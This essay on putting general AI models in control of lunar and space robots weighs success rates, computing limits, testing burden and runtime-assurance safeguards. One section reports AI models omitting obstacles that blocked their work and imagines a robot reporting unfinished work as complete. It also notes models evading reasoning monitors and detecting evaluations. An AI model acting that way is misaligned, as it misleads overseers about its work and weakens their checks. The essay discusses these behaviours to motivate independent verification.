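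The factory figure also doesn't apply to other tasks. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous version of the model unscrewed a light bulb in 92 per cent of attempts, but its success rate was only 36 per cent for screwing one in and 32 per cent for using a dustpan.

The simulated test is closer to what a robot would face at a new site. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 scenes. A building robot could likewise rehearse on Earth and take its notes to the Moon.

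In the third test, the robotics company XDOF ran each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored more than twice the 19.6 per cent that GPT-6 Astra had scored two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to unfold a T-shirt in this test, after 143 failed attempts by other models. Any limit based on current success rates may therefore soon be out of date.

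Consistency is a separate problem. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had gotten wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Errors in visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

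A model might therefore judge the stone to be loose in one picture and buried in another taken from slightly further left. Engineers could have the robot take several pictures, ask the model about each one, and call a person if the answers differ. Like Perseverance's repeated position checks, this wouldn't catch a mistake that is repeated every time.

### What may not carry over to space

In *Space AI*, Wang (2025) notes that most AI methods were developed in conditions that space lacks, such as plentiful data, easy maintenance, fast communication and frequent human oversight. The October 2026 review *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* explains in detail what this could mean for robots.

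**Movement and contact.** When researchers tested wheels on soil during aircraft flights that briefly reproduce low gravity, the wheels had less grip and sank deeper than in ground tests with the same load. So engineers can't reproduce lunar driving just by making a robot lighter on Earth. A model trained on Earth would probably overestimate how hard the pad builder can push before its wheels slip. In orbit, moving an arm also moves the spacecraft it is attached to, so the same joint movement puts the hand in a different place than it would on the ground.

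Glare can overload a camera, and deep shadow can hide a surface. Software can fill the gaps with plausible detail, but it can't recover what the camera didn't record. The robot may need another exposure, another viewpoint or a sensor that doesn't depend on light, such as touch.

**Computing power.** The Moon has no air to cool a computer, and a hot computer may have to slow down, leaving the robot to act on older pictures. Large models also need a lot of memory. On a small computer suitable for robots, one robot model used 7.4 gigabytes and had a 79 per cent success rate on a simulated benchmark, while another used 19.2 gigabytes and reached 95 per cent. A compressed model has since reached 96 per cent with 1.4 gigabytes, so memory is becoming less of an obstacle. Radiation may be a harder problem. When researchers exposed an AI processor to protons, it sometimes gave wrong answers without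 signalling an error.

**Data.** The large collections of robot recordings used for training contain no free-floating robots. Simulation can help, but not always enough. In a mock lunar landscape, a program trained on highly varied simulations grasped objects in 8 of 25 attempts, compared with 2 of 25 for one trained on less varied simulations. Both sets of simulations used Earth's gravity, so the results don't show how well either program would grasp objects in lunar gravity.

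A general-purpose model's knowledge of what objects are should transfer better than its knowledge of how they move. It will probably be more reliable at recognising the tip of a boulder than at judging how hard to push it. A measured force limit is a safer guide to how hard to push than the model's estimate.

### On Earth, at a base or on the robot

The location of the model determines which delays it can remove:

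| Location | Delay it removes | Delay that remains | Authority it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Earth, as a planner | Most of the human thinking time | Signal travel and loss of contact | None, if people approve every plan |
| At a nearby base, as a supervisor | Signal travel to Earth and loss of contact with Earth | The model's own thinking time and gaps in local radio | To approve actions without asking Earth |
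| On the robot | All communication delay | The model's own thinking time | To act without outside approval |

**On Earth.** At the simulated lunar outpost, human review took 300 of the 308.5 seconds a robot waited for an answer. If a model on Earth needed 10 seconds instead, the wait would be

2 × (1.27 + 3) + 10 ≈ 18.5 seconds

This saving disappears if a person has to check every answer, so it would mostly apply to low-risk steps such as resetting a breaker. On Mars, a planner that works at any hour could also reduce the number of restricted sols. Claude's routes for Perseverance show that a general model can do part of this planning.

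**At a base.** A model at the base can still help during the 13.4 days when Earth is below the outpost's horizon and a model on Earth can't. A base can also give its computer more power, cooling and radiation shielding than a robot can carry. The local link could carry live video, which would be difficult over VIPER's 256-kilobit-per-second link to Earth.

Suitable models are starting to appear. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans tasks lasting several minutes and lets robots work as a team. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model checks raw video for failures during a task instead of relying on still pictures. However, every robot on the site would depend on the same computer and share the model's mistakes.

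An onboard AI model makes the most sense for robots that fly, work underground or travel out of radio range. Google DeepMind offers a model that runs on the robot and can adapt to a new robot body with a few hours of data. For a pad-building robot that stays near a base, an onboard model adds little beyond protection against radio failure.

A distant model can also leave quick reactions to simple programs that run on the robot. In one experiment described in the October review, GPT-6 Astra wrote small programs that controlled a robot between the model's decisions. In the 12 trials on a real robot, the goal was only to touch a button. The method suits delayed links well, though, because a model at the base could write a program such as "push until the load reaches this value, then stop", and the robot could run it without waiting for the next message.

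In another experiment, a smaller model trained for robot work proposed movements, and GPT-6 Astra accepted or corrected them. Together they completed 24 of 50 simulated tasks, compared with 13 when Astra controlled the arm directly. The smaller model supplied about 86 per cent of the movements. On a different benchmark, where the smaller model had no training for the tasks, Astra did better alone. So a general model may be most useful when it supervises a narrow model that is well trained for the task, and less useful when the narrow model lacks that training.

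### More actions, more testing

Anything that lets a general model solve unforeseen problems also lets it do things nobody has tested. A robot with 3 actions can combine them into 243 five-step sequences, and one with 20 actions can combine them into 3.2 million. A model that writes its own movements has no fixed list of actions.

Testing even one task thoroughly takes a long time. To be 95 per cent sure that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers need about 3,000 attempts without a single failure, because

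0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

XDOF can run 480 trials a day with six robot stations, so this would take about a week per task. A new version of the model would have to be tested again.

Engineers could instead restrict the model to a short list of tested movements. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) suggests that this can make the robot less successful. When GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot from camera images, it succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at a difficult object-selection test. When it chose from a list of preset movements, using text descriptions of the scene, it succeeded in only 25 per cent of attempts at an easier one. The second setup took away the camera images as well as the freedom of movement, so it isn't clear which change mattered more.

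The October review describes a test with the opposite result. A decision model called Jev completed none of 20 simulated tasks when it chose the force at each joint of an arm, and 9 of 20 when it chose among ready-made skills with help from a simulator. A list of skills helps if the skills fit the job. "Lift blade" and "back up" are good candidates for the pad builder, but nobody can list in advance every useful way to deal with an odd-shaped boulder.

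### Problems that a model doesn't report

Stop-and-ask depends on the robot reporting honestly what went wrong. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

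These were computer tasks, but the same habit would be serious on a building site. If a buried stone kept the pad builder from compacting one corner, the model might finish the rest and report the strip as complete. The failure detectors described earlier might miss the weak corner because the robot's movements would all look normal, and then nobody would know about it until a rocket landed there.

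A project should therefore check the work by measuring it. A second robot could drive over each strip and record its height and firmness, and the strip would count as finished only when the readings were within limits. The instructions could also require the model to list every step it skipped, a kind of fix that helped in Codex.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. Good behaviour in a test may therefore be weaker evidence of good behaviour at work. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so a robot's monitors should check what the machine physically does and not rely only on the model's explanation.

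People can also trick a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language. Google has a test of several hundred harmful requests disguised as normal ones. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 per cent of them, up from 82 per cent for an earlier robot model. Trickery is probably a smaller risk for a lunar robot than for one in a home, because few people can send it messages.

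### Limits that don't depend on the model

Engineers can reduce all of these risks by giving the model bounded authority, which means limiting the actions it can carry out, whatever plan it produces. For the pad builder, the limits could cover the area it may enter, the load on its blade and its speed. The model could still produce a new way to deal with the stone, as long as the blade load stayed below the limit. It would not be allowed to change the limits, its own code or its goals. A machine that builds landing pads does not need those permissions, although some designs for Philosopher probes would grant them all.

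Something other than the model has to enforce the limits. One method, called runtime assurance, works like this:

1. The model proposes a movement.
2. A separate program calculates every position the robot could be in shortly afterwards, allowing for errors up to a stated size.
3. If a tested fallback could still bring the robot to a safe state from all of these positions, the movement goes ahead.
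4. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

For a robot approaching the edge of a trench, the program needs to keep a clearance of at least

position error + speed × computing time + steering error + braking distance

Suppose the position error is 25 centimetres, the robot moves at 10 centimetres per second, the computer takes 2 seconds, steering adds 5 centimetres and braking adds 10. The robot then has to stay at least 60 centimetres from the edge. If heat slows the computer so that it takes 10 seconds, the clearance rises to 140 centimetres. The program has to detect the slowdown and either stop the robot earlier or slow it down.

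The October review describes a ground test in which such a program kept a simulated spacecraft pointing within a permitted range. The guarantee holds only if the program models the physics correctly, the disturbances stay within the assumed limits and the fallback works. On the small satellite InnoCube, engineers set up an independent monitor to watch a learned controller and switch to an idle mode if the controller broke a limit. The monitor never had to step in during the reported experiments, so the flight didn't test its response. Idling was acceptable because the satellite could get enough sunlight even while tumbling, but it wouldn't be acceptable for a robot holding a beam.

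Some failures get past even a perfect checker of this kind:

- **The wrong goal.** A robot can level the wrong strip without breaking any safety limit. The review describes OrbitTAMP, which uses a language model to turn written instructions into numbers for a spacecraft manoeuvre. With automatic checks and two rounds of correction, one model's share of exact translations rose from 75 to 88 per cent, and further rounds didn't help. An instruction can be in a valid form and still mean something the operator didn't want.
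- **A hazard nobody included.** A checker that calculates slopes and distances would have let Spirit drive onto the thin crust.
- **A shared fault.** If the checker uses the same camera or computer as the model, one failure can mislead both.
- **Doing nothing.** A robot that stands still breaks no movement limits, so engineers also need a rule that raises an alarm when work stops.

### Would narrower robots be safer?

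The case for narrow robots is largely that they are easier to test. Engineers can try a machine with a few functions in nearly every situation it is meant to handle, then fix its failures one by one, as Moravec described. Such a machine also won't come up with a plan that surprises them. Freitas and Merkle made a similar argument against putting AI in self-copying factories.

Narrow software can be dangerous too. The Hitomi satellite broke apart because simple programs acted on a wrong estimate and wrong settings. A robot with narrow software also depends on people whenever it meets something unforeseen, and sometimes they can't answer in time. If the robot would otherwise certainly be lost, a general model could improve its chances even without being very reliable.

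An onboard model must not cause more losses than it prevents. Suppose a robot has a 1 per cent chance per mission of a fault that would destroy it before people could respond, and the model could repair half of these faults. The model would save one robot in 200. But if it controlled the robot all the time and made a fatal mistake in 1 per cent of missions, it would destroy two robots for every one it saved.

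The model would do much less harm if it had control only during such emergencies. A simple rule could give it control when, for example, the battery will run out before the next contact and every planned fallback has failed. The rule should be separate from the model, so that the model's own output can't trigger the handover. Engineers would also have to rehearse the handover on Earth, because something that happens once in a hundred missions is almost never tested in space.
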